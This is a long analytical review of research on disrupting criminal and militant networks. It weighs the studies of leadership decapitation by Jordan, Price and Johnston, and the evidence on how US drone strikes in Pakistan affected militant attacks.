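Van Elteren and his coauthors cite a 2020 operation as a real example of quick recovery. Police in France, Britain and the Netherlands broke into an encrypted phone network and made more than 800 arrests, but British drug markets soon rebounded to record levels.

The model is weaker evidence than that operation in one respect, because van Elteren and colleagues calibrated it to the shape of the recorded network, not to what followed particular arrests. It also treats every relationship as equal in both directions, so a boss and a driver have the same power over each other. The University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a statement on the published study, advises police to keep watching how a network changes after they intervene. Diviák's *Structural resilience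 and recovery of a criminal network after disruption* (2024), which uses simulations of a street gang, similarly warns that recovery may leave a group more tightly knit.

Striking again quickly is a partial answer. According to *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network*, a network takes time to settle after an attack, and police who strike again within that time can treat the network as static. If the two cells in the courier example need a month to find each other, pursuers have that long to raid both while neither can warn the other. Capturing the courier would be better than killing him, since nobody else knows people in both cells.

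### Brokers, specialists or the whole middle?

*Modeling Terrorist Networks, Complex Systems at the Mid-range* (2014) gives the usual case for removing brokers, which is that commands cannot spread without them. Simulations provide some support for this. In *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017), David Bright and colleagues compared removing brokers with removing the best-connected people, those who held money, and those who held the chemicals for making drugs. Removing brokers disrupted the networks in the fewest steps. But counting broken connections would favor brokers in any such test, since arresting a chemist may stop production without disconnecting the remaining members from each other.

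Actual arrests may fall far short of the ideal. Between 2014 and 2016, the Brazilian Federal Police raided a dark-web ring that shared images of child sexual abuse. In *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation on the dark web*, da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020) found that the arrests damaged the network's structure about as much as random removals would have. Breaking up the network completely would have required removing about 60 percent of its core users. The arrests may still have been well worth making, because the police aimed to stop abusers, whatever their position in the network.

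Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, simulated attacks on an online drug market with 7,295 users. Removing the most central users worked when the attack was large. When attackers could reach only a small part of the market, they deterred more trade by removing many weakly connected users or by flooding the market with misleading signals than by removing central users.

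The case for targeting specialists depends on how long a group needs to replace them. A rough measure of the damage from removing a member is the share of the group's work that stops, multiplied by the time until someone else can do it. Suppose a leader's death stops all attacks, but a successor takes over in two weeks. The group loses half a month of attacks. If a bomb maker's arrest stops only a quarter of the attacks but the group needs eight months to train another, it loses the equivalent of two months of attacks. By this measure, removing the bomb maker does four times as much damage as removing the leader.

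However, people with rare skills can sometimes be replaced quickly. Duijn and his coauthors identified coordinators, owners of growing-equipment shops, and specialists such as electricians as the weak points of the cannabis trade. But in their simulations, attacks on people with valuable roles also failed, because other criminals could supply the same skills.

Gutfraind (2018), in *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model*, examines replacement more generally. He divides a group into foot soldiers and "leaders", a category that includes weapons experts and financiers as well as commanders. Their numbers change as follows:

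change in leaders = promotions − departures − leaders removed

change in foot soldiers = recruits − departures − foot soldiers removed.

Promotions rise with the number of foot soldiers, because foot soldiers gain experience and become leaders. Recruitment rises with the group's overall strength, which gives more weight to a leader than to a foot soldier. A group can therefore lose leaders and grow weaker for a time, then recover as a large pool of foot soldiers produces new leaders. Gutfraind proves that, in his model, a group will collapse if its strength and its number of foot soldiers both decline under steady pressure. A decline in strength and the number of leaders does not always lead to collapse.

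The best target in the model depends on where replacement is slowest. If recruits are plentiful but few of them ever become leaders or experts, counterterrorism forces should concentrate on the leaders and experts. If promotion is quick, they should concentrate on the foot soldiers before they rise. Gutfraind warns that the losses easiest to inflict are often the easiest for the group to replace. The model leaves out any effect of killings and arrests on recruitment. That effect could reverse the advice in a war where raids anger many people.

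Mid-level operatives have skills that foot soldiers lack and are more exposed than top leaders, but their value as targets also depends on how quickly the group can replace them.

McChrystal targeted this whole middle layer instead of looking for the one person who held al-Qaeda in Iraq together. His force could not know everyone in the network, so it could not work out which member the rest depended on. But it could begin without knowing the network well, since each capture could reveal more of it.

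This approach needs a great number of raids, any of which can hit the wrong house. Once a force has learned something about the network, it can reduce that number by choosing targets more carefully.

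## Does losing its leader bring a militant group to an end?

Most militant groups survive for years after losing a leader, although the loss probably makes them more likely to end, especially if they are young. The three scholars who produced the best-known statistical evidence disagree. Jenna Jordan concluded in 2009 that decapitation is ineffective and may even prolong a group's life. In 2012, Bryan Price found that it makes groups much more likely to end, and Patrick Johnston found that it helps governments win wars. The three counted different things, and their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

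### Jordan's 298 cases

Jordan examined 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group's top leader or another senior figure died or went to prison. She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and 17 percent, or about 51 cases, met that test, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*.

Some groups would have ended anyway, so Jordan also looked at groups that had never lost a leader. Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that 70 percent of these collapsed, a higher rate than among groups that had lost a leader. The gap was especially wide for large, old and religious groups. Jordan inferred that removing a leader may keep alive a group that would otherwise have dissolved.

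The 17 percent and the 70 percent are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of cases and the second is a share of groups. If a government arrests ten leaders of the same group in turn, and the group collapses after the tenth arrest, counting cases gives one success in ten, even though the group is gone. Repeated losses are common. Jordan's later database has 1,276 cases but only 180 groups, according to *Book Review Roundtable* (2021), by Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues. That is about seven cases per group. Hamas alone accounts for 81, according to *Leadership Decapitation* (2023), Miller's review of Jordan's book.

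Comparing groups that lost a leader with groups that didn't can also mislead, because a group has to survive for a while before anyone can catch its leader. Suppose there are 200 groups for which losing a leader makes no difference. In the first five years, half of them end, all with their original leaders. Governments then capture the leaders of 40 of the 100 survivors. Over the next five years, half of the groups that lost a leader end, and so do half of those that didn't.

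| | Groups | Ended within ten years | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a leader | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Never lost a leader | 160 | 130 | 81% |

The two shares differ only because the groups that ended early had no time to lose a leader, so the gap is not evidence that capturing leaders keeps groups alive. Jordan's comparison may be skewed in the same way, which would make decapitation look less useful than it is, though the percentages alone do not show by how much.

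### Following groups year by year

Price avoided this problem by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to compare treatments. He compared each group only with others that had survived as long. If a group ended in its third year, he left it out of the comparison for the fourth. If it was still active when his study period ended in 2008, he treated it as having survived at least until then.

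The method yields a hazard rate, the rate at which groups that have reached a given age come to an end. Dividing one hazard rate by another gives a hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means groups that lost a leader ended at twice the rate of otherwise similar groups, and a ratio of 1 means the loss made no difference.

Price studied 207 groups from 65 countries. With a few exceptions, he included only groups that had carried out at least four attacks and killed someone, to leave out minor groups that tend to vanish after an attack or two. He counted a group as having begun with its first attack and ended with its last, provided that two years then passed without violence. His models accounted for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and for the wealth and political system of the country it fought.

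Groups that had lost a leader ended at 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of other groups, depending on whether Price assumed the effect of the loss lasted one year, two years or indefinitely. When he let the effect change with a group's age, the ratio was almost 8.8 in the first year and about half that after ten years. He concluded that losing a leader might have no effect on a group that is more than about twenty years old.

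A ratio of eight sounds like a death sentence, but what it means depends on how likely the group was to end anyway. Price estimated the average lifespan at 16.2 years. Suppose, then, that an ordinary group ends at a constant rate of 1/16 a year. If r is the hazard ratio, the chance that a group ends within a year is

1 − e^(−r/16).

| Hazard ratio | Chance of ending within one year | Chance of ending within two years |
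|---|---|---|
| 1 (no leader lost) | 6% | 12% |
| 4 (about ten years old) | 22% | 39% |
| 8 (first year or two) | 39% | 63% |

Even at a ratio of eight, the group has a 61 percent chance of lasting the year. Thirty percent of Price's groups ended within two years of losing a leader, which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 3 in this example. The example is approximate, partly because the 16-year average includes groups that lost leaders, and groups that kept theirs presumably ended at a rate below 1/16 a year.

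Price's formula for the ratio is e^(2.17 − 0.073t), where t is time in years. The ratio is still about 2 at twenty years and does not fall to 1 until about thirty. Price says there may be no effect at twenty years, presumably because the estimate has become so uncertain by then.

Price also describes the formula's t in two ways, sometimes as the group's age and sometimes as the years since it lost its leader. His advice that governments strike early in a group's life follows only if t is the group's age. If t is the time since the loss, the formula just means that the danger to the group fades as it recovers.

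### Were the groups already failing?

A weak or careless group may be more likely both to lose its leader and to collapse, so the two events could go together even if neither caused the other. Price tested for this by looking at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, since a car crash is as likely to kill the head of a strong group as of a weak one. Groups that lost a leader this way ended at 2.5 times the rate of groups that did not.

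That result supports the view that leaders matter, but it is fragile. Price had only 11 such groups, and none ended in the year its leader died. An effect this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time. But some of these leaders had been ill for years, which gave their groups time to prepare, so a sudden loss might do more damage.

Price also found that groups were more likely to end after a leader resigned or his followers threw him out. In the year of the change, the ratio was 4.7 for resignations, 5.8 for expulsions and 7.2 for killings and captures, and the differences could be due to chance. He suggests that governments unwilling to kill could shame a leader or set factions against him. But leaders often resign because their group is failing. Price's leadership changes also include cases in which a leader accepted a cease-fire and entered politics, which is almost by definition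 the end of the group's violence.

### Comparing hits with misses

It is hard to tell whether a leader's death caused a group's defeat or resulted from it. Velupillai Prabhakaran, one of the leaders on Johnston's list, headed the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka. Soldiers killed him in May 2009 as they overran the last land the group held. His death coincided with the government's victory, but the army could reach him because it had nearly won.

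Johnston tried to get around this problem by comparing what followed successful attempts on leaders with what followed failed ones. Governments choose when to go after a leader, often at a turning point in the war, but luck may decide whether the attempt succeeds. If so, the wars in which the leader escaped show roughly what would have happened in the others had the attempt failed.

Some leaders seem to have survived attempts on their lives by luck. In 1916 a team working for the American army poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and was only mildly ill. Russian agents hid explosives under the seats of a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but his plans changed and he rode with a different driver.

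Johnston found 118 attempts on top leaders, 46 of them successful, in 90 counterinsurgency campaigns from 1975 onward. He left out rumored plots and operations in which the leader had left before the attack began. In years when a government removed a leader, the campaign was 27 percentage points more likely to end, and the government 32 points more likely to win, than in years when attempts failed. These differences are large, since in an average year a campaign had about a 9 percent chance of ending and a 5 percent chance of ending in a government victory.

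The estimates are also imprecise. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 12 to 43 percentage points for the war ending and from about 18 to 46 for a government victory. Johnston gives the underlying counts in separate results for short and long campaigns. Governments won in 15 of the 44 years in which they removed a leader, and in 1 of the 58 in which they tried and failed. The difference is large, but it depends on only 16 victories, and about two-thirds of the successful removals did not bring victory that year.

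The method also works only if luck decided which attempts on leaders succeeded. Johnston checked whether the successful and failed attempts differed in the country's wealth, population, army size, political system, terrain or distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. But none of these measures shows who was winning at the time, and an army closing in on a beaten group is more likely to kill or capture its leader, as the Sri Lankan army did. If five of the 15 victories were like that one, leaving them out would reduce the 32-point gap to about 24.

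The cases are also not all independent. At least seven of the 46 leaders belonged to Sikh separatist groups in the Indian state of Punjab, where the police were fighting all of these groups at once. Anything that weakened the whole insurgency could have produced several apparent successes for decapitation.

In her review of the two 2012 studies, Jordan objected that failed attempts are the wrong comparison for judging a policy. A government deciding whether to target leaders at all needs to know how groups fare when no one targets their leaders. She added that groups whose leaders survived an attempt may have lost other leaders before.

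Johnston had partly anticipated her argument. In a separate analysis, he compared years with attempts to similar years without them and found that removing a leader raised the chance of victory by about 29 percentage points, while a failed attempt made little difference. He calls this analysis more speculative because governments do not time their attempts at random. But it suggests that the difference in outcomes between successful and failed attempts comes mainly from the benefit of success and much less from any harm done by failure.

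### Groups, endings and ranks

The three studies differ so much in design that they could all be accurate and still produce opposite headlines.

| Study | What it covers | What counts as success | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 losses of top and other senior leaders, 1945–2004 | Two years of inactivity | Groups that never lost a leader | 17% of cases succeeded |
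| Price, 2012 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | The group's violence ends, at any time | Groups that had survived equally long | 3.6 to 6.7 times the rate of ending |
| Johnston, 2012 | 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 campaigns | The war ends, or the government wins, that year | Failed attempts | 27 points for ending, 32 for victory |

A group can "end" in Price's data without being defeated. He recorded the FMLN, an alliance of guerrilla groups in El Salvador, as ending in 1991 because it signed a peace agreement. The government may have welcomed that outcome, but the alliance had not fallen apart.

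Johnston's data on guerrilla wars can include groups that did not attack civilians, which most studies of terrorism would exclude. Jordan argues that this difference alone would produce different results, though she admits that she has not found a satisfying way to separate insurgents from terrorists. The political scientist Megan Stewart raises the same problem with Jordan's book. In the roundtable by Tankel and colleagues, she argues that the features that help a terrorist group survive are the ones that make it an insurgent movement. If she is right, Jordan has shown that insurgencies using terrorism are hard to destroy by removing their leaders, but smaller groups that use only terrorism may be easier to destroy this way.

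The target's rank also affects the outcome. In her 2019 book, *Leadership Decapitation*, Jordan finds that removing the top leader is more likely to stop a group's activity than removing someone just below him. Price and Johnston counted only top leaders, so they should have found more success than Jordan did in 2009, even if all three had used the same groups and definition of success.

### Why some groups survive

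Price expects most terrorist groups to be vulnerable to losing their leader because, he argues, they are secretive, violent and held together by shared values. Violence binds members to one another and to a leader whose personal authority persuades them to take risks. A group that pursues an ideal also needs someone who can say what the ideal demands, which is harder than paying wages. According to the Belfer Center's summary of his work, none of these characteristics alone is likely to make the loss of a leader crippling, but together they speed a group's demise.

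The Solar Temple, a religious group, fits this account well. Only its leader could really explain its complicated mixture of Christian, Egyptian and apocalyptic beliefs, and the group ceased to exist after he killed himself. Price also cites the Red Army Faction, a left-wing group in West Germany. After its leader, Andreas Baader, was arrested, his successors may have been better managers, but none had the same control. The example also counts against this account, because the group kept attacking into the early 1990s and did not disband until 1998.

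Jordan mainly objects that this theory predicts too much success. If every terrorist group is violent, secretive and devoted to a cause, these characteristics cannot explain why some collapse and others recover. She points out that many groups also offer money or a sense of belonging, and that a leader's personal authority can turn into rules that outlast him. Price never defines charisma precisely enough to check which groups depend on it.

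*Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan 2014) argues that some groups are resilient because they have a bureaucracy and the support of the people around them. A bureaucracy has a settled way of choosing the next leader, and its staff can keep working in the meantime. Supporters supply recruits, money, information and places to hide. Jordan's book adds ideology as a third source of strength, because a widely shared belief does not disappear with the leader who preached it. Hamas, which runs social services as well as an armed wing, has all three.

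This theory offers a reason why a group's age matters. A new group may depend on its founder for nearly everything, while an old one has probably had time to divide up the work and replace people. Price and Jordan both find that decapitation has little effect on groups more than about twenty years old. By Price's reckoning, bin Laden's death came too late to have much effect on al-Qaeda's chances of survival.

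Johnston found the opposite. Removing a leader raised the chance of victory by 28 percentage points in campaigns of up to ten years and by 46 points in longer ones. He suggests that the loss can break the morale of fighters who are already tired. But the figure for long campaigns comes from only 11 years in which governments removed a leader, and they won in five of them. Jordan also suspects that the result would change if Johnston had separated groups in their second decade from older ones, though he had too few cases to do this reliably.

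The evidence on size is also mixed. Jordan finds that large groups withstand the loss of a leader better. This fits Price's raw counts, in which 36 of the 37 groups with fewer than 100 members ended after losing a leader, compared with 57 of the 94 larger ones. But small groups often ended even when they kept their leaders, and Price's full models show no reliable difference by size.

A weakness of the resilience theory is that bureaucracy can result from losing leaders as well as help a group survive their loss. Whiteside argues that al-Qaeda in Iraq standardized its succession rules after Zarqawi's death. Its successor, the Islamic State, went further in 2019, after American forces killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. It announced a new caliph without revealing who he was, so followers had to give their loyalty to the office. If groups become more bureaucratic after surviving several such losses,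 a researcher who studies them later may give bureaucracy too much credit for their survival.

Better data on leaders and organizations would help test both theories. In *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)*, Ligon, Logan and Harms (2025) describe a new dataset of 280 terrorist groups and 295 leaders active between 2008 and 2017. It begins where Price's data stop and covers the rise of the Islamic State. So far they have used it to describe groups and their leaders, but have not yet produced a new estimate of what happens when a group loses its leader.

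### Are religious groups harder to break?

Jordan and Price seem to contradict each other most directly on religion. Jordan finds religious groups the most resistant to decapitation. According to Miller, she also finds that Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to resume attacks within a year of losing a leader. Price reports that religious groups were easier to destroy than nationalist ones after losing a leader.

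Price's own counts go a long way toward explaining the disagreement. They show how many groups of each kind had ended by 2008.

| Type of group | Ended after losing a leader | Ended without losing one |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 49 of 55 (89%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Nationalist | 23 of 36 (64%) | 23 of 38 (61%) |
| Religious | 17 of 36 (47%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Among groups that lost a leader, religious ones were the least likely to end and left-wing ones the most likely, as Jordan would expect. But religious groups that kept their leaders hardly ever ended, and those that lost one collapsed at nearly twice their rate. For nationalist groups, the rate was about the same whether or not they lost a leader. Jordan is right that religious groups usually survive the loss of a leader, and Price is right that the loss may matter more to them.

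His statistical model produces a similar result. Among groups that kept their leaders, religious ones ended at about 23 percent of the rate of nationalist ones. Price then writes that a religious group that loses its leader is almost five times as likely to end as a nationalist group. Judging from his description of the model, that figure probably measures how much more the loss raises the rate for religious groups than for nationalist ones. If so, after losing a leader, religious groups end at about 1.15 times the rate of nationalist groups (0.23 × 5), and the two kinds are almost equally fragile.

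The raw counts ignore how long each group had existed, and many of the religious groups were still active when the study ended, so some may have collapsed since. Johnston found no clear difference between Islamist and other insurgencies, but he had only ten cases in which an Islamist group lost its leader, too few to settle the matter.

### The fall of Shining Path

Supporters of decapitation cite Shining Path most readily, and it is one of three case studies in Jordan's book. In 1992 the group was setting off car bombs in Lima, and many Peruvians feared it might take power. That September, police raided a house they had been watching and captured the group's leader, Abimael Guzmán. The following year he called from prison for peace talks. Some of his followers obeyed, but others fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand until soldiers captured him in 1999. Small remnants survived in remote coca-growing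 valleys.

Shining Path never again came close to threatening the state after Guzmán's arrest. The arrest would count as a failure under a strict two-year test, however, because the group was still killing people in 1994.

Jordan attributes Shining Path's decline mainly to its weak bureaucracy and its loss of local support. There is good evidence for the loss of support. The group had murdered village leaders and others who defied it, and by 1992 many peasants had formed armed patrols to keep it out. This resistance would have hurt the group even if Guzmán had stayed free.

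Shining Path's weak bureaucracy does not seem to compete with decapitation as an explanation for the group's decline. Having no settled way to choose a successor does a group little harm until it needs one, and Guzmán's arrest exposed a weakness that might otherwise have stayed hidden for years. By Jordan's own theory, this kind of group should collapse when it loses its leader. The arrest probably explains why the decline was so sudden, and the peasants' hostility helps explain why the group never recovered.

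### Killing or capturing the leader

Johnston finds that killing leaders works better than capturing them. Compared with years in which governments made no attempt to remove a leader, killing one raised the government's chance of victory by about 37 percentage points. Capturing one raised it by about 7, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Price finds that both methods make groups more likely to end and that neither is clearly better.

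Jordan's 2009 results suggest that killing works better than arrest for top leaders, but that arrest works better for the people just below them. Wilson Quarterly suggests that prisoners of that rank may give up useful information, or that their arrest leaves no martyr for the others to rally around.

Killing leaders may not be five times as effective as capturing them. Johnston classed only 25 attempts as nonlethal, so his estimate for captures is very uncertain. The true effect could be anywhere from a 12-point reduction in the chance of victory to a 25-point increase. Leaders also tend to die in battle when their side is losing, so some of the benefit he attributes to killing may come from the army's wider success. Jonas Savimbi, who led the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, died in combat in February 2002, and his successors signed a cease-fire six weeks later. His death clearly hastened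 the end of the war, but the Angolan army had been wearing UNITA down for years.

Captured leaders can also return. Foday Sankoh, who led a brutal rebel group in Sierra Leone, appears on Johnston's list in 1997 and again in 2000. Indonesian forces captured Xanana Gusmão, the leader of the resistance in East Timor, in 1992. Ten years later he became the first president of independent East Timor.

A captured leader can still urge his group to make peace, as Guzmán did when he called for peace talks. Turkey captured Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the PKK, in 1999, and Johnston credits the capture with the group's steep decline. The PKK resumed fighting five years later. In 2025 Öcalan called on it from prison to disband, and it announced that it would. That was 26 years after his capture, far too long to credit the arrest alone, but his call carried weight, and he could make it only because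 he had been captured rather than killed.

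## Do attacks fall or rise after a leader is killed?

Most militant groups outlive their leaders by years, so it matters whether they attack more or less during that time. The best-studied case is the American drone campaign in Pakistan. Groups there seem to have carried out more attacks in the months after a drone killed one of their leaders than after a drone missed, but attacks fell in the areas where the drones flew. Both findings can be true, because a leader's death and the constant threat of a strike affect a group differently.

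The CIA began its drone campaign in Pakistan in June 2004 and carried out more than 400 strikes. Nearly all of them hit the Federally Administered Tribal Areas, a mountainous region on the Afghan border where the Pakistani state had little presence. The main targets were al-Qaeda, the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network, a group allied with the Afghan Taliban. The number of strikes rose from five in 2007 to about 120 in 2010. Unlike a raid, a drone strike yields no prisoners or papers, so the CIA relied mainly on surveillance, intercepted calls and informers to find its next target.

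### More attacks after a hit than after a miss

Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, studied 13 groups between 2004 and 2015 using the hit-or-miss comparison, which relies on luck to separate the leaders who died from those who escaped. Press reports described 137 strikes as aimed at a named leader. Because American officials have reason to exaggerate the importance of the people they kill, Rigterink used only the 45 of these strikes in which a Stanford University project that profiles militant groups recognized the target as a leader.

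Fifteen of the strikes killed the leader and 30 did not. In some of the failed strikes, the leader had already left or had not yet arrived, and in others he was wounded but survived. The successful and failed strikes were similar in most respects, including the group, the district and the number of recent strikes. But the CIA killed its targets more often in later years, so Rigterink adjusted for changes over time that affected all the groups.

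After a hit, a group carried out 47.7 percent more attacks in the second month than after a miss, 70.3 percent more in the third and 52.5 percent more in the sixth. Groups carried out about seven attacks a month after a miss, so these increases add up to roughly 12 extra attacks over the three months. The estimates for the other three months were also positive, but small enough to be due to chance. Rigterink found no clear effect of a hit after the seventh month, and no detectable effect of a miss.

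Rigterink found little sign that groups were simply bringing forward attacks they had already planned. The next attack came about 13 days sooner after a hit than after a miss, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and attacks did not clearly drop in later months to offset the increase.

### Leaders who hold their men back

Rigterink thinks the most likely explanation is that leaders restrain their subordinates. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (the leader) relies on agents (the operatives) who have different goals and whom he cannot fully supervise. To control them, he has to tell them what to do and punish those who disobey. Both require contact, which can reveal his location. His successor will probably have less authority at first, and the killing gives him a new reason to avoid contact.

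Operatives may want more violence than their leaders for several reasons. Leaders have usually been in the group longer and have seen that killing civilians reduces support for it. Some operatives joined because they were drawn to violence, and others may gain loot or promotion from it. Rigterink cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States that found leaders were less prone to violence than followers.

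A group can become weaker and still attack more often if its new leader restrains it less. Suppose a group's operatives can carry out ten attacks a month and the leader stops four, leaving six. After he is killed, his successor can stop only two. If the operatives are as capable as before, attacks rise to eight a month. Even if the leader's death makes them less capable, attacks still rise as long as they can carry out more than eight a month, because stopping two leaves more than the original six.

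Rigterink tested this explanation against three others.

| Explanation | What should follow a hit | What Rigterink found |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders lose control | More unclaimed attacks, splits and infighting | All three increased |
| The group loses skill | Small, easy attacks replace large ones | No sign of this |
| The group wants to show strength or take revenge | Prompt attacks on hard targets, which the group claims | More claimed attacks and more attacks on military targets, but no increase in attacks with American victims |
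| Civilian deaths anger people | More attacks after strikes that kill civilians | No sign of this |

Unclaimed attacks may indicate that a leader has lost control, because a leader who could not prevent an attack may still disown it. Leaders of the Pakistani Taliban and the Haqqani network denied several attacks that their men had probably carried out. But claimed attacks rose too, which fits a show of strength better than a loss of control. The evidence on infighting is weak because the data contain only about 40 cases and the trends already differed before the strikes.

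Rigterink also reports that the increase was larger for the two groups with the strongest central control, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Her explanation predicts this, because a leader who never had much control cannot lose much. But the result for the Taliban depends on only two strikes, one that hit its target and one that missed.

### Whose attacks increased?

The biggest weakness in Rigterink's study is that it counted attacks by all of al-Qaeda's branches, including those in Iraq, Yemen and North Africa, as attacks by the group whose leaders the drones were targeting in Pakistan. The central organization and its South Asian branch carried out only 44 of these 1,849 attacks. When she counted just those 44, the overall increase disappeared.

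Her results by region show the same thing. After a hit, attacks did not rise in Pakistan or Afghanistan, but they did in the rest of the world, where the al-Qaeda branches were fighting. Al-Qaeda accounts for six of the 15 hits, so the main result depends heavily on what its distant branches did after about six deaths.

Rigterink defends her choice by arguing that al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan tried to control the branches, and that some branch leaders spent time there. She suggests that a new leader would find it hardest to control the operatives farthest away. That is plausible, but wars in Iraq and Yemen also raised and lowered the number of attacks in those years. She tried adjusting for regional trends, but so few leaders died that it is hard to be sure the affiliates were responding to their deaths. She concedes that readers who reject her treatment of the branches may have to conclude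 that killing a leader does not change how often his group attacks.

### Do groups turn to softer targets?

Max Abrahms and Philip Potter had already made the principal-agent argument in *Explaining Terrorism* (2015). They found that groups in the Middle East and North Africa were more prone to attack civilians if they lacked centralized leadership. They also studied the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group that turned to terrorism during the uprising that began in 2000. They concluded that its low-level members already had reasons to attack civilians, and that pressure on its leaders had freed them to do so.

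In *Leadership Matters*, Abrahms and Mierau (2017) compared the effects of successful and failed strikes on leaders in the Afghanistan-Pakistan region and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both regions, groups shifted their attacks from military to civilian targets after a successful strike. Abrahms and Mierau attribute the shift mainly to the greater freedom of lower-level members, who had fewer scruples about killing civilians.

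Rigterink says her results echo theirs, but her figures support only part of that claim. She coded nearly every attack in the data as having a civilian target, so her finding that attacks on civilians rose is almost the same as her finding that attacks rose. Attacks on private targets, a narrower category, rose by about half in the third and sixth months after a hit. Attacks on military targets rose by 70 to 80 percent in the second, third and sixth months. These figures suggest that groups attacked all these targets more often rather than switching from hard targets to soft ones.

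She also points out that Abrahms and Mierau, in the earlier study, had to treat all the groups in Afghanistan and Pakistan as one because their source did not distinguish them well. If attacks on civilians were already increasing while the CIA was becoming more accurate, successful strikes would appear to cause a shift that was happening anyway. This criticism does not apply directly to their results from Israel and the Palestinian territories.

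The principal-agent argument also depends on the leader wanting restraint. If he favors killing civilians as much as his men do, his death removes no check on them. Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), which presents Abrahms's views, makes an exception for the Islamic State. The group's Iraqi predecessor had ignored al-Qaeda's orders to stop beheading people, so its own leaders were unlikely to be restraining it.

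### Fewer attacks where the drones flew

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, studied places instead of groups. They counted the strikes and terrorist attacks in each of the tribal areas' seven districts, called agencies, for every week from January 2007 to September 2011. They then compared weeks with and without strikes, adjusting for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected all of them in a given week.

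This method assumes that the exact week of a strike depends partly on luck. Clouds can hide a target, the drones may be in use in another war, or an official who has to approve the strike may be unavailable. These problems can push a strike into the next week, and they are unrelated to how violent the district is.

Johnston and Sarbahi estimate that a drone strike reduced attacks in a district from an average of 0.88 a week to 0.68, or by nearly a quarter. They also estimate that the number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73, but warn that this probably overstates what drones can achieve. Militants did not seem to move their attacks elsewhere, since attacks also fell within 25 kilometers of a district where a drone had struck and did not clearly increase at any distance up to 150 kilometers.

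Strikes that killed a leader were associated with a drop in attacks about two and a half times as large as strikes that did not. Johnston and Sarbahi defined "leader" more broadly than Rigterink did, and they compared weeks with these strikes to other weeks rather than to failed attempts. They may therefore have measured the effect of killing many useful people, most of whom Rigterink would not have counted as leaders.

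They found no firm evidence that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. A weekly count also mixes attacks before the strike with those after it, so if a drone struck on a Thursday, an attack on the Monday of that week counts as though it came afterward. Part of the apparent drop could therefore come from strikes on militants who were already lying low.

Mir and Dylan Moore avoided this problem by studying the drone program as a whole. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), they compared parts of the tribal areas where American drones could fly with parts where they could not. In the year before the program, the affected area had about 21 insurgent attacks and 100 casualties a month. They associated the program with nine to 13 fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month, so it may have cut violence by about half or more.

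| Study | Where the attacks took place | Comparison | Change in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigterink | Worldwide | Six months after a leader's death and after a miss | Up 48 to 70 percent in three of the months |
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Districts in the tribal areas | Weeks with and without a strike | Down nearly a quarter |
| *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* | The area open to drones | Areas where drones could and could not fly | Down by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 |

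These results conflict less than they seem to. A district can become quieter for a week while a group based there carries out more attacks abroad two months later. Rigterink's figures for Pakistan show no increase in attacks there after a hit, and about 20 percent fewer in the fourth month. The studies of the tribal areas could not have detected an increase in Yemen or Iraq.

Johnston's worldwide study is harder to reconcile with Rigterink's. He also compared hits with misses, but found fewer insurgent attacks after the hits. One likely reason for the difference is that Johnston counted only top leaders, while only two of the 15 leaders killed in Rigterink's data had ever been first in command of their groups. Many of the governments in Johnston's study also had armies on the ground that could take advantage of the confusion after a leader's death, whereas the CIA could strike the tribal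 areas but could not occupy them.

### How fear of drones disrupted the groups

Attack counts cannot show why the tribal areas became quieter. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir draws on fieldwork and interviews with people who lived through the campaign, including mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. He finds that both groups lost bases, had more desertions, and fractured after 2008, when the United States greatly expanded its surveillance and strikes.

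The deaths of leaders and specialists caused only part of this damage. Drones could also disrupt the work of many people they never fired at. Mir found that members constantly expected a strike, which crippled ordinary movement and communication. Leaders avoided phones, stopped attending meetings and sometimes lost contact with their men for months.

Members also suspected one another of spying for the drone program, and a group could lose a loyal member over a mistaken suspicion. Mir believes this distrust helped break up the groups.

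Mir doubts that anger over civilian deaths led many people in the tribal areas to join the militants, although many critics of the campaign argued that it would. The militants he interviewed described desertions and a shortage of men rather than many new recruits. When volunteers did come forward, both groups struggled to use them because any newcomer might be a spy.

His interviews are limited evidence on recruitment. Surviving mid-level members may not have known how many people joined other units, and recruits angered by the strikes may have died before he could interview them. Strikes can also anger people far from the battlefield. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to bomb Times Square in New York in 2010, said he had planned the attack in response to drone strikes in Pakistan.

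Local opinion is hard to measure too. One researcher interviewed 116 residents of the tribal belt, and two-thirds favored the strikes, according to War on the Rocks. That sample is too small to represent a region of more than three million people. Johnston and Sarbahi cite surveys that link opposition to the strikes with anti-American feeling, but they add that anger does not necessarily lead people to join a militant group, partly because recruits risk dying in drone strikes themselves.

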